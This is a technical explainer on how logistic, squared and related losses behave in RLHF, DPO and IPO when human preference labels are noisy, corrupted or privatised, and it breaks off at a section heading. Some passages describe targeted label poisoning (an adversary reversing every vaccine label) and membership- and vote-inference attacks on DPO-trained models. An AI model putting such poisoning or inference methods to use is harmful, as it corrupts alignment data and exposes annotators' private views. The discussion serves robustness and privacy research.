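# Squared and logistic losses for learning from noisy human preferences: robustness, privacy and tractability

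## How models learn from human comparisons, and how the labels go wrong

Learning from human preferences means training a model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models rely on it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects comparisons, uses them to fit a reward model that scores each response, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

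Fitting a model to comparisons requires a loss function, which penalizes each prediction according to the label a person gave. The standard choice is the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label. The main alternative is the squared loss, the square of the difference between a prediction and its target. The choice between them matters most when some labels are wrong, or when someone has deliberately scrambled the labels to protect the privacy of the people who gave them.

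### From a comparison to a score

A preference record has four parts: a prompt $x$, two responses $a^1$ and $a^0$, and a label $y$, which is 1 if the person chose $a^1$ and 0 if they chose $a^0$. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give the example of a well-known summarisation dataset in which the prompt is a public Reddit post, a language model writes two summaries, and an annotator marks the one they prefer. Many annotation forms also ask how much better the chosen response is, but the standard loss does not use the answer.

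The reward model assigns a score $r(x,a)$ to each response, and the margin is the difference between two scores, $m = r(x,a^1) - r(x,a^0)$. To get from a margin to a probability, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(a^1 \succ a^0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a^1)}}{e^{r(x,a^1)} + e^{r(x,a^0)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \sigma(m).$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,a^1)}$ gives the second form. A margin of 0 means that people choose each response half the time, a margin of 1 means that they choose $a^1$ about 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms. Because each response gets a single score, the model also cannot represent a group that prefers A to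 B, B to C and C to A. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats such preferences separately.

Training then adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over the records, where $m$ is the preferred item's score minus the rejected item's score.

Learning a reward from comparisons is essentially binary classification, as Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues point out in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). If the label is recoded as $s = +1$ or $s = -1$, the quantity to minimise is the average of $\ell(s\,m)$, and choosing $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ gives the standard objective. Unlike in ordinary classification, the input is a pair of responses and the output $m$ must be a difference of two rewards, so swapping the responses reverses the sign of both the output and the label. The loss $\ell$ doesn't have to be logistic,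 and a developer can replace it without changing the rest of the pipeline.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model, yet it fits the same objective. It starts from the goal of RLHF's last stage, which is to maximise expected reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood before preference training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. This problem has an exact solution,

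$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained (the language model itself, seen as a distribution over responses), uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its implicit reward, and minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$ as before.

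Jiang and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one has a margin of $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$, which gives a predicted preference of only 53%. To reach a margin of 1, the odds between the two responses have to change by a factor of about 22,000. That change is smaller than it seems, because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to many tokens multiply.

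### What counts as a wrong label

If the true margin between two responses is 1, 27% of people will choose the lower-scoring one without making a mistake. The Bradley-Terry probability already accounts for this honest disagreement, and a good reward model should reproduce it. Such disagreement is common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each response to a set of open-ended questions and found that the spread of ratings varied greatly between items. When several people have judged the same comparison, a developer can keep their split as a soft label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does, so that a three-to-one vote becomes 0.75 instead of 1.

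A flip is another matter: the person preferred $a^1$ and the file has $a^0$. A slip of the mouse will do it. The simplest model reverses every label independently with the same probability $\eta$, the flip rate. Experimenters produce this noise by hand. For *PLC-DPO* (2026), they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a standard dataset with probabilities from 0 to 0.30. If the true preference probability is $p$, the probability in the noisy data is

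$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p.$$

Flips move every probability towards one half, but never past it as long as $\eta$ is below one half. If $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the observed probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.05 instead of the true 2.2. Nobody could tell from the labels on that pair alone whether the preference is strong and recorded with noise, or mild and recorded perfectly.

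Real labelling errors often favour one side. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers answers from GPT-4 to those from an older model, whatever their quality. They argue that one-sided noise reduces to the symmetric kind, because swapping the order of a pair only changes the sign of the reward difference. In their illustration, the first response is truly better in 80% of pairs and those labels are all correct, while half of the labels on the remaining 20% are wrong. After random reordering, this becomes a uniform error rate of 10%. However, if the bias attaches to a recognisable style, the errors are still concentrated on the pairs where the disfavoured model wrote the better answer, and the error rate on those pairs can be far above the average.

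Peter Huber's 1964 corruption model makes no assumptions about what the bad labels look like. Each label comes from the mixture $(1-\alpha)G + \alpha B$, where $G$ is the clean distribution and $B$ is arbitrary and unknown. This suits spam, because a developer has no reason to think that a vote-spamming bot flips a fair person's answer at a steady rate. The bot may always vote for the first response, or for one company's model. Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of model answers, has released 10,000 records that it flagged as bot or adversarial. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses these alongside about 155,000 records from Arena users. With $p = 0.6$, random flips at a rate of 0.2 lower the observed probability to 0.56, which leaves the majority preference unchanged. Huber corruption with $\alpha = 0.2$ can put it anywhere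 between 0.48 and 0.68, so the majority label can be wrong however many votes come in.

In Huber's model, chance still determines which labels are corrupted. An adversary who reads the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change does more damage with the same number of changes. Suppose 2% of the records concern vaccines and the adversary may alter 2% of all labels. Huber corruption at that rate would affect about one vaccine record in fifty. The informed adversary reverses all the vaccine labels, so the reward model learns the opposite of what people think on that topic while appearing normal on others. A guarantee against Huber corruption does not automatically extend to this adversary. For instance, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) assumes that when data arrive in rounds, the bad distribution in one round is independent of the other samples.

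### How noisy the data are

Label noise is usually measured by agreement between annotators, which doesn't separate errors from honest disagreement. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with each other close to 80% of the time. On a two-way choice, a flip rate of $\eta \approx 0.11$ would produce that figure if every disagreement came from independent errors about a shared right answer, because $1 - 2\eta(1-\eta) \approx 0.8$. The same figure could also arise with no flipped labels if annotators honestly disagreed on enough close comparisons.

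Annotators agree less often when the material is harder to judge. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compares long research reports and includes only pairs whose scores were within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The increase may have come from annotators correcting misreadings or from those in the minority giving in to the majority.

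Some reported agreement figures are much higher, but they need careful interpretation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.890 over 40,476 comparisons, where 1 would be perfect. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most, discarded comparisons where even those three were far apart, and calculated kappa on the remaining data. The weighting also penalises large disagreements heavily and small ones lightly, so kappa barely falls when two people say "slightly better" in opposite directions, even though a loss function that uses only binary labels would treat their answers as opposites.

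Asking the same person twice isolates error better than comparing different people, because differences in taste between people play no part. Ten participants in the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for repeats in two existing datasets. These contain ratings from 0 to 100 rather than comparisons, so the figures don't show how often a person would reverse a choice. In PRISM, the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20% of near-duplicate items. One person rated an identical exchange, a "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful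 a prompt is, 29% of the ratings on differently worded but equivalent prompts were more than 15 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, in PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful on average (a correlation of −0.65), and that leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels does not average out noise that is biased in one direction.

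*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of label noise for whole datasets: 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF (an early set of comparisons from Anthropic) and 48% in SHP, which comes from online forums. The HH-RLHF figure cannot be a rate of purely random errors. If it were, no model could match more than 61% of the held-out labels, but Jiang and colleagues trained three small models on that dataset with ordinary DPO, and the models matched 62.5%, 64.8% and 66.2%. So either many of the "noisy" labels are not errors, or the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. (Jiang and colleagues also cannot rule out that the base models had already seen the dataset.) The optimal transport paper treats the noise as depending on the example, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement.

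Checking preference labels for errors requires a task where the correct answer is known, and few language tasks qualify. In robot control, the experimenter writes the reward function, so labels can be checked against it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time on two simulated hand-manipulation datasets. Error rates above one half suggest that the annotators were judging something other than what the reward function measures. A noise model that assumes every label is flipped with the same probability, below one half, does not cover this case.

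None of this gives a flip rate that a developer could safely assume for a new dataset. The rate is known, however, for noise that people add on purpose to keep the labels private.

### Why the labels may need protection

Jiang and colleagues note that a person's preferences on politically charged or ethically sensitive prompts may expose their stance, beliefs or group membership, and that the risk is greater in areas such as health care, finance and law. The label is the sensitive part of the data because the prompt and the responses are often public or machine-written.

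Trained models do leak such data. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a record was in the training set. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) describes one for preference records. It divides each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model, then subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the preferred response's. A large difference suggests that the model trained on the record. The attack's score is the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.93 against Mistral-7B trained with DPO on Stack Exchange answers, but 0.52 against the same model trained with a reward model and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In the PPO pipeline, only the reward model trains directly on the records, and the attack did not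 test it. On film reviews, an easier task, the DPO score fell to 0.56.

A trained model can reveal how somebody voted, as well as whether their record was in the training set. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who guesses the preferred response from the model's own scores. They counted only the attacker's extra success on training pairs, after subtracting what the base model already revealed and what any model learns about preferences in general. Ordinary DPO raised the attacker's success by between 7.4 and 9.8 percentage points on three datasets. Training methods with a formal privacy guarantee kept the gain below one point.

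The formal guarantee is differential privacy. In words, changing one person's data must hardly change the probability of any outcome. The central form trusts the learner with the raw data and restricts what comes out. For a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$, any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

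A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often zero. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who initially considers two versions of a record equally likely can become at most 73% sure of either one.

The local form trusts nobody. A randomiser $\mathcal{R}$ changes each label before the learner sees it, and for any two labels $y$ and $y'$,

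$$P[\mathcal{R}(y) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{R}(y') \in S].$$

Randomised response, which flips each label with a suitable fixed probability, satisfies this. The local and central guarantees usually differ in what they protect as well as in who must be trusted. The local guarantee for labels leaves the text unprotected, while the central guarantee that Zhou and colleagues use also protects the prompt and both responses. Jiang and colleagues mix the two, protecting only the label but letting the trainer see it. A given $\varepsilon$ therefore means different things in different papers.

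A formal guarantee also does not determine what an attacker can do in practice. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that, for DPO models trained on OpenAssistant conversations, ordinary fine-tuning with differential privacy did not protect well enough against membership inference. Training on synthetic preferences generated with differential privacy brought the attack's performance close to random guessing.

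### The terms of a guarantee

Theorems about these methods bound the suboptimality gap $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. Here $\pi^*$ can be any comparison policy, and is often the best one.

Most such theorems assume realizability, which means that the true model is in the class the learner searches. If the true preferences are cyclic, for example, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward model can represent them, so the assumption fails and the bound no longer applies as stated.

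The data must also cover the right responses, which concentrability measures. Suppose the comparison policy gives a certain answer half the time and the policy that generated the data gives it once in a thousand. The ratio of these probabilities is 500, and the learner has seen very few judgements of that answer. Single-policy concentrability requires coverage of the comparison policy's responses only. The all-policy version is a much stronger requirement because the data must cover every policy in the class, including bad ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, DPO's guarantees need all-policy concentrability. χPO, a variant with an extra penalty for straying from the reference model, needs only the single-policy version.

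## What each loss does with a single comparison

A preference record affects a model only through the margin $m$, which is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. The margin is positive when the model agrees with the label. The gradient of the loss at $m$ determines how strongly the record influences the model, and the curvature determines how quickly that influence changes with $m$.

### Three formulas

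Developers train DPO policies and most reward models with the logistic loss. In Square χPO, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with squared loss on the probability, the Brier score. They also changed DPO's margin by adding the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to its logarithm. Squared loss on the margin leaves out the sigmoid and sets a target $t$ for the gap between the two scores. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) derived identity preference optimisation (IPO) from it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

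| Loss | Formula | Gradient in $m$ | Curvature in $m$ | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $-(1-\sigma(m))$ | $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ | Reward models, DPO |
| Squared on the probability | $(1-\sigma(m))^2$ | $-2\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))^2$ | $2\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))^2(3\sigma(m)-1)$ | Square χPO |
| Squared on the margin | $(m-t)^2$ | $2(m-t)$ | $2$ | IPO |

A negative gradient means training raises the margin. The logistic gradient is always negative, and its size is the probability the model gives to the opposite label. The Brier score's gradient is the logistic gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which is close to zero whenever the model is confident in either direction. It is largest in size, at 8/27 (about 0.30), when the model gives the recorded label a probability of one third. At lower probabilities the curvature is negative, so the loss is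 not convex.

Squared loss pushes the margin towards $t$ from either side, with a gradient proportional to the distance from $t$. With $t = 1$, a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 6 has a gradient of $+10$, so training lowers the margin even though its sign is already right.

Near $m = 0$, the logistic loss and the Brier score behave almost identically apart from scale. At $m = 0$ the logistic loss has a gradient of $-0.5$ and a curvature of 0.25, and the Brier score has exactly half of each, so doubling its learning rate would make up the difference. DPO starts from a margin of zero on every pair, so the choice between these two losses has little effect until the margins have grown.

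When the margin includes the factor $\beta$, the target $t$ is 1/2 in the original IPO and 1 in other papers. Doubling $\beta$ converts the first convention to the second, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 becomes 0.2.

### A wrong label on a confident pair

Suppose a model scores response A 6 points above response B, so it is 99.75% confident that people prefer A. The model is right, but the file lists B as the preferred response, so $m = -6$. The table gives each loss and the size of its gradient with $t = 1$, both for this record and for a pair on which the model is only mildly confident.

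| Loss | Value at $m=-6$ | Gradient size | Value at $m=-1$ | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6.00 | 0.998 | 1.31 | 0.731 |
| Squared on the probability | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.534 | 0.287 |
| Squared on the margin | 49 | 14 | 4 | 4 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant scales every gradient in its row equally, so the fair comparison is within each row. As the model's disagreement with a wrong label goes from mild to extreme, the size of the gradient grows by about a third under the logistic loss, grows by a factor of 3.5 under squared loss on the margin, and falls by a factor of nearly 60 under the Brier score. The common claim that squared loss is more robust to bad labels therefore holds only when the loss is applied to probabilities rather than margins.

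Zhou and colleagues argue for the Brier score because it can never exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit, so corrupted labels may do more damage under log loss. Bounded values matter a great deal in proofs, but training updates depend on the gradient, and the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin also never exceeds 1 in size. Under DPO, the gradient from a wrong label is at most twice the gradient from a label on a pair where the model has no preference.

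The Brier score's tolerance of wrong labels also makes it respond weakly to correct labels when the model is confidently wrong, because the gradient depends only on the margin and the label, not on which of them is wrong. At $m = -6$, a correct label produces a gradient of only 0.005 in magnitude, about 200 times smaller than under the logistic loss. A reward model that picks up a strong bias early on will therefore be slow to unlearn it.

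The example also overstates the risk for IPO a little, because a policy trained by IPO with $t = 1$ has most of its margins between $-1$ and 1, so a record at $m = -6$ would be rare. On this scale a margin of 1 is already confident, and a wrong label on such a pair gives a gradient of 4, compared with 2 for a pair at zero. The logistic loss has the same ratio of two. The gradient of 14 becomes a real risk when something other than IPO has set the scale of the scores, for instance when a developer switches an existing reward model to a squared loss on its margins.

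### What random flips do to the fitted model

One stray label is a different problem from a steady rate of flips. For the second problem the important property is properness. A loss is proper if its average reaches its minimum when the predicted probability equals the true one. Suppose people choose $a^1$ with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$. The average log loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

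and its derivative in $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it. The average Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the minimum is again at $q = p$. Both losses are proper.

The two losses still weight errors differently. Predicting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.99 gives an excess log loss of 0.071, and predicting 0.5 when it is 0.6 gives 0.020, so the first error counts three and a half times as much. The excess Brier scores for the same errors are 0.008 and 0.010. A reward model that cannot fit every pair exactly will therefore fit lopsided pairs less accurately under the Brier score than under log loss.

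Both losses are proper, but label flips still bias their estimates because the average is now taken over the noisy labels. In the earlier example, with a true probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, both losses lead, with enough data, to the noisy probability of 0.74, and the margin shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The Brier score does not avoid this by limiting the effect of wrong labels on a confident model, because it also limits the effect of correct ones. At $q = 0.9$ the average gradient is 0.16 for the logistic loss and 0.029 for the Brier score. Both are positive, so both losses lower the margin, though the Brier score does so more slowly.

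Larger margins shrink proportionally more. At this flip rate, a margin close to zero keeps 60% of its size, while a margin of 4.4 falls to 1.34. Even the largest margins fall below $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Since the best regularised policy shifts the log-odds between two responses by $m/\beta$, shrinking the margin has the same effect as increasing $\beta$. The effective $\beta$ is 2.1 times as large for a true margin of 2.2 and 3.3 times as large for a true margin of 4.4, so no single change to $\beta$ can correct both.

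Flips at a rate below one half preserve the ranking within each pair, because they never move a probability past one half. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward orders all responses correctly, the regularised policy earns more true reward than the reference policy. The proof does not require correct margins, although the margins affect how large the improvement is.

However, when each response has a single score, the fitted scores can order every compared pair correctly and still rank the responses wrongly overall. Take four responses with true scores $A = 4.4$, $B = 4.2$, $D = 2.1$ and $C = 0$, and suppose annotators compared only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 20% of the labels flipped, the fitted margin of A over C is 1.34. The margins of B over D and of D over C are each 1.02, which puts B 2.04 above C. B therefore ranks above A, although A has the higher true score.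 Flips shrink large margins more than small ones, so a response placed by one large margin can fall below a response placed by two smaller ones. Nishimori and colleagues rule out this design by assuming that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

Squared loss on the margin responds to flips in another way. Its average,

$$p(m-t)^2+(1-p)(m+t)^2,$$

reaches its minimum at $m = t(2p-1)$. The fitted margin is thus a straight-line function of the probability. With $t = 1$ it is 0.8 for $p = 0.9$, and flips at a rate of 0.2 bring it to 0.48. If the scores can vary freely, or are linear in the model's parameters, every fitted margin shrinks by the same factor, $1-2\eta = 0.6$, and one change of scale puts them all right. So the loss under which a single outlier pulls hardest is also the one that uniform flips distort most simply. The drawback is that it compresses strong preferences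 even when the labels are clean. In the four-response example it puts B above A with no flips at all, 1.56 to 0.98.

These results describe the point that training would reach with unlimited data and time. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a limited number of gradient steps instead, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They measure how often the trained model puts the wrong response ahead on new pairs. In their setting prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferred answers, and each answer is a single token. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error stays near zero for every flip rate up to

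$$\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. With more data the tolerable flip rate approaches one half, and with loosely packed clusters it takes many more records to get there. The theorem covers the logistic loss, squared loss on the margin and several others at once. That is plausible for early training, when margins are small and most losses act alike.

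### Why IPO gives the margin a target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had a different failure in mind from wrong labels. They were concerned about labels that all agree.

The general objective is to maximise the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the policy that generated the data, and $\Psi$ is any increasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds, which rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. The objective therefore rewards a small gain where people already almost all agree more than five times as much as a much larger gain where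 they are evenly split.

When people always prefer one response, so that $p = 1$, only an infinite margin gives the right probability. The best policy then never produces the losing response, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect.

Small samples of people are often unanimous about a pair of responses, even though the whole population seldom is. If 80% of people prefer the first response and only one person judges the pair, the observed frequency is 0 or 1. If three people judge it, all three will choose the first response 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would push every margin to infinity.

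The remedy is to take $\Psi(p) = p$, which cannot exceed 1. For two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, the best policy chooses the winner with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This is 51% for $\beta = 10$, 62% for $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% for $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO's optimal policy chooses the winner 100% of the time in all three cases.

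Turning this objective into a loss takes one more step. Write $h = m/\beta$ for the difference in log-ratios between winner and loser. Each record supplies two regression targets: $h$ should be $1/\beta$ with the winner listed first, and 0 with the loser listed first. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

which is squared loss on the margin with $t = 1/2$. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in some features, this is ordinary linear regression, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out.

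Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems with no prompts. One had three possible actions and one comparison for each pair, and all three results were consistent with a single ranking. For every $\beta$ they tried, DPO converged to always choosing the top action. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when $\beta$ was large. At $\beta = 1$ its exact solution gives the three actions probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%. DPO also drove to zero the probability of an action that had never won. They consider this the more common danger in practice, because when a dataset is small compared with the number of possible responses, some responses appear only rarely or once and may never win.

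A further test used four actions, with cyclic preferences among the first three. The fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beat the second 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO chose the fourth action and DPO chose the first, which the paper attributes to the weight that log-odds give to the 99% preference. That explanation is doubtful because, when every pair appears equally often, the exact logistic solution ranks actions by total wins, which puts the fourth first. The DPO result must therefore be at least partly due to the sampling of pairs or incomplete training.

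### The hinge loss and its relatives

Other losses besides the logistic can also produce runaway margins, and there are other ways to stop them besides IPO's target. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and IPO as members of one family. Any function $f(m)$ that slopes downwards at zero can serve as the loss, and the policy that minimises it is the best regularised policy for the reward model that minimises the same $f$. The paper takes further members of the family from the older literature on classification.

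The best-known other member is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, which penalises a pair only while its margin is below 1. It is the basis of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes as a hinge-loss variation of DPO. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-action test with six losses at $\beta = 1$. The table shows the result for each loss alongside the pull of a wrong label at $m = -6$.

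| Loss | Formula | Method | Gradient size at $m=-6$ | Policy in the three-action test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | DPO | 0.998 | Always the top action |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | None at the time | 403 | Always the top action |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | None at the time | 0.005 | Always the top action |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | SLiC | 1 | Stays nearer the reference |
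| Squared on the margin | $(m-1)^2$ | IPO | 14 | Stays nearer the reference |
| Truncated quadratic | $(\max(0,1-m))^2$ | None at the time | 14 | Stays nearer the reference |

The last two columns are unrelated because they depend on different parts of the loss. Its shape at large negative margins determines how hard one wrong label pulls, and its shape at large positive margins determines whether margins grow without bound. The hinge loss does reasonably well on both. Under IPO's loss, a wrong label pulls hard on the margin but can eventually take it only as far as $-t$, which it reaches if the model memorises the label.

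The Savage loss is the same function as the Brier score, since $1/(1+e^m) = 1-\sigma(m)$. Tang and colleagues tried it with DPO's margin before Square χPO, although Zhou and colleagues believe Square χPO to be the first alignment method to use the Brier score. Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses, but it is not convex. The Savage loss's result in the three-action test means that squaring the probability does not by itself stop margins from growing. For that, Square χPO relies on its stronger penalty for leaving the reference model and a limit on the size of the margin.

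Nishimori and colleagues go further with symmetric losses, for which $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is a constant. The simplest is the sigmoid loss, $1-\sigma(m)$. Flipping labels at random with probability $\eta$ multiplies the average loss by $1-2\eta$ and adds a constant, so the best model is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, and training doesn't require knowing the flip rate. The Brier score is bounded but not symmetric, because $(1-\sigma(m))^2+\sigma(m)^2$ rises from 0.5 at a margin of zero towards 1 at large margins. The drawback of the sigmoid loss is that it is not proper. Its average is lowest at an infinite margin whether 60% or 99% of people prefer a response, so it recovers the ranking but not the strength of the preference. The IPO paper's criticism of DPO therefore applies even more strongly to the sigmoid loss.

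### Do margins run away in practice?

IPO's argument is mathematically sound, but it concerns the exact minimum of the logistic loss, and training may stop far short of it. If plain gradient descent could adjust a single margin freely, starting from zero, the margin after $T$ units of training (steps times learning rate) would satisfy $m+e^m = 1+T$. A margin of 5 would take about 150 units and a margin of 10 about 22,000. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained on their three comparisons for 18,000 steps with nine samples per step, so each comparison appeared about 54,000 times. Language model developers typically go through a preference dataset only once or a few times.

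Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping can curb the problem. They also argue that RLHF is less prone to it than DPO because developers regularise the separate reward model, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. On this account, the problem comes from using a logistic loss without any other restraint, and a developer could equally well keep the loss and add the restraint.

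Experiments on language models give IPO partial support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Under all three losses, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With IPO, quality fell less and the policy stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, which does not fit the theory well, because SLiC's hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 1 and so should have done better than DPO.

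Part of IPO's advantage comes from comparing the losses at equal $\beta$. Tang and colleagues show that for small margins any smooth loss in the family acts like IPO's with $\beta$ multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. That factor is 1 for $(m-1)^2$, the version Rafailov and colleagues used, and 1/2 for the logistic loss. At the same $\beta$, IPO therefore regularizes the policy about twice as strongly as the logistic loss does from the start of training.

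Tang and colleagues compared six losses, tuning $\beta$ separately for each. They trained small models on summaries that an 11-billion-parameter preference model had relabelled, and used the same preference model as the judge. The six losses reached similar peak quality at a similar distance from the reference model. The two quadratic losses peaked at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. In a second test, with the original human labels and a PaLM 2 model as judge, all six did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1 and again peaked at about the same level. They conclude that choosing $\beta$ well appears to matter more than choosing the loss. The models they trained were much smaller than those of Rafailov and colleagues, who found that IPO's control over drift was best at their largest size, so whether this conclusion holds for large models remains an open question.

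The timing of the decline also casts doubt on IPO's explanation. Rafailov and colleagues found that the most loosely restrained policies performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The models had not yet seen any record twice, so repetition could not have driven up each pair's margin. More likely, many records push on the same feature, such as length. The smaller models' implicit rewards followed response length much more closely than the larger models' did. Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relation, at any model size, between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the policy's summaries were. A proof that rankings survive noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that the policy's quality does.

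Another objection is that a target for the margin does not really enforce the KL penalty. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that both DPO and IPO mishandle the penalty because the preference data and the reference policy do not cover the same responses. In an example from the IPO paper's appendix, the reference model spreads its probability evenly over three responses and the data compare only the first two. IPO's loss fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the third unconstrained. A policy that gives the third response a probability of 99% therefore has the same loss as one that gives it 33%, though it is far from the reference. In summarisation experiments, Tang and colleagues found that the squared log-ratios these losses restrain tracked the KL divergence well when $\beta$ was large and poorly when it was small.

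In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) keeps the logistic loss but changes the labels. The method trains a separate preference model, then fits the policy to that model's predicted probabilities instead of the recorded choices. Zhang proves a tighter error bound than for DPO with ordinary labels, because the predicted probabilities vary less than individual votes. Using these probabilities also removes the incentive for infinite margins. If the preference model predicts a probability of 0.8 for a pair that one annotator judged, the logistic loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39.

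## Correcting the loss when the rate of wrong labels is known

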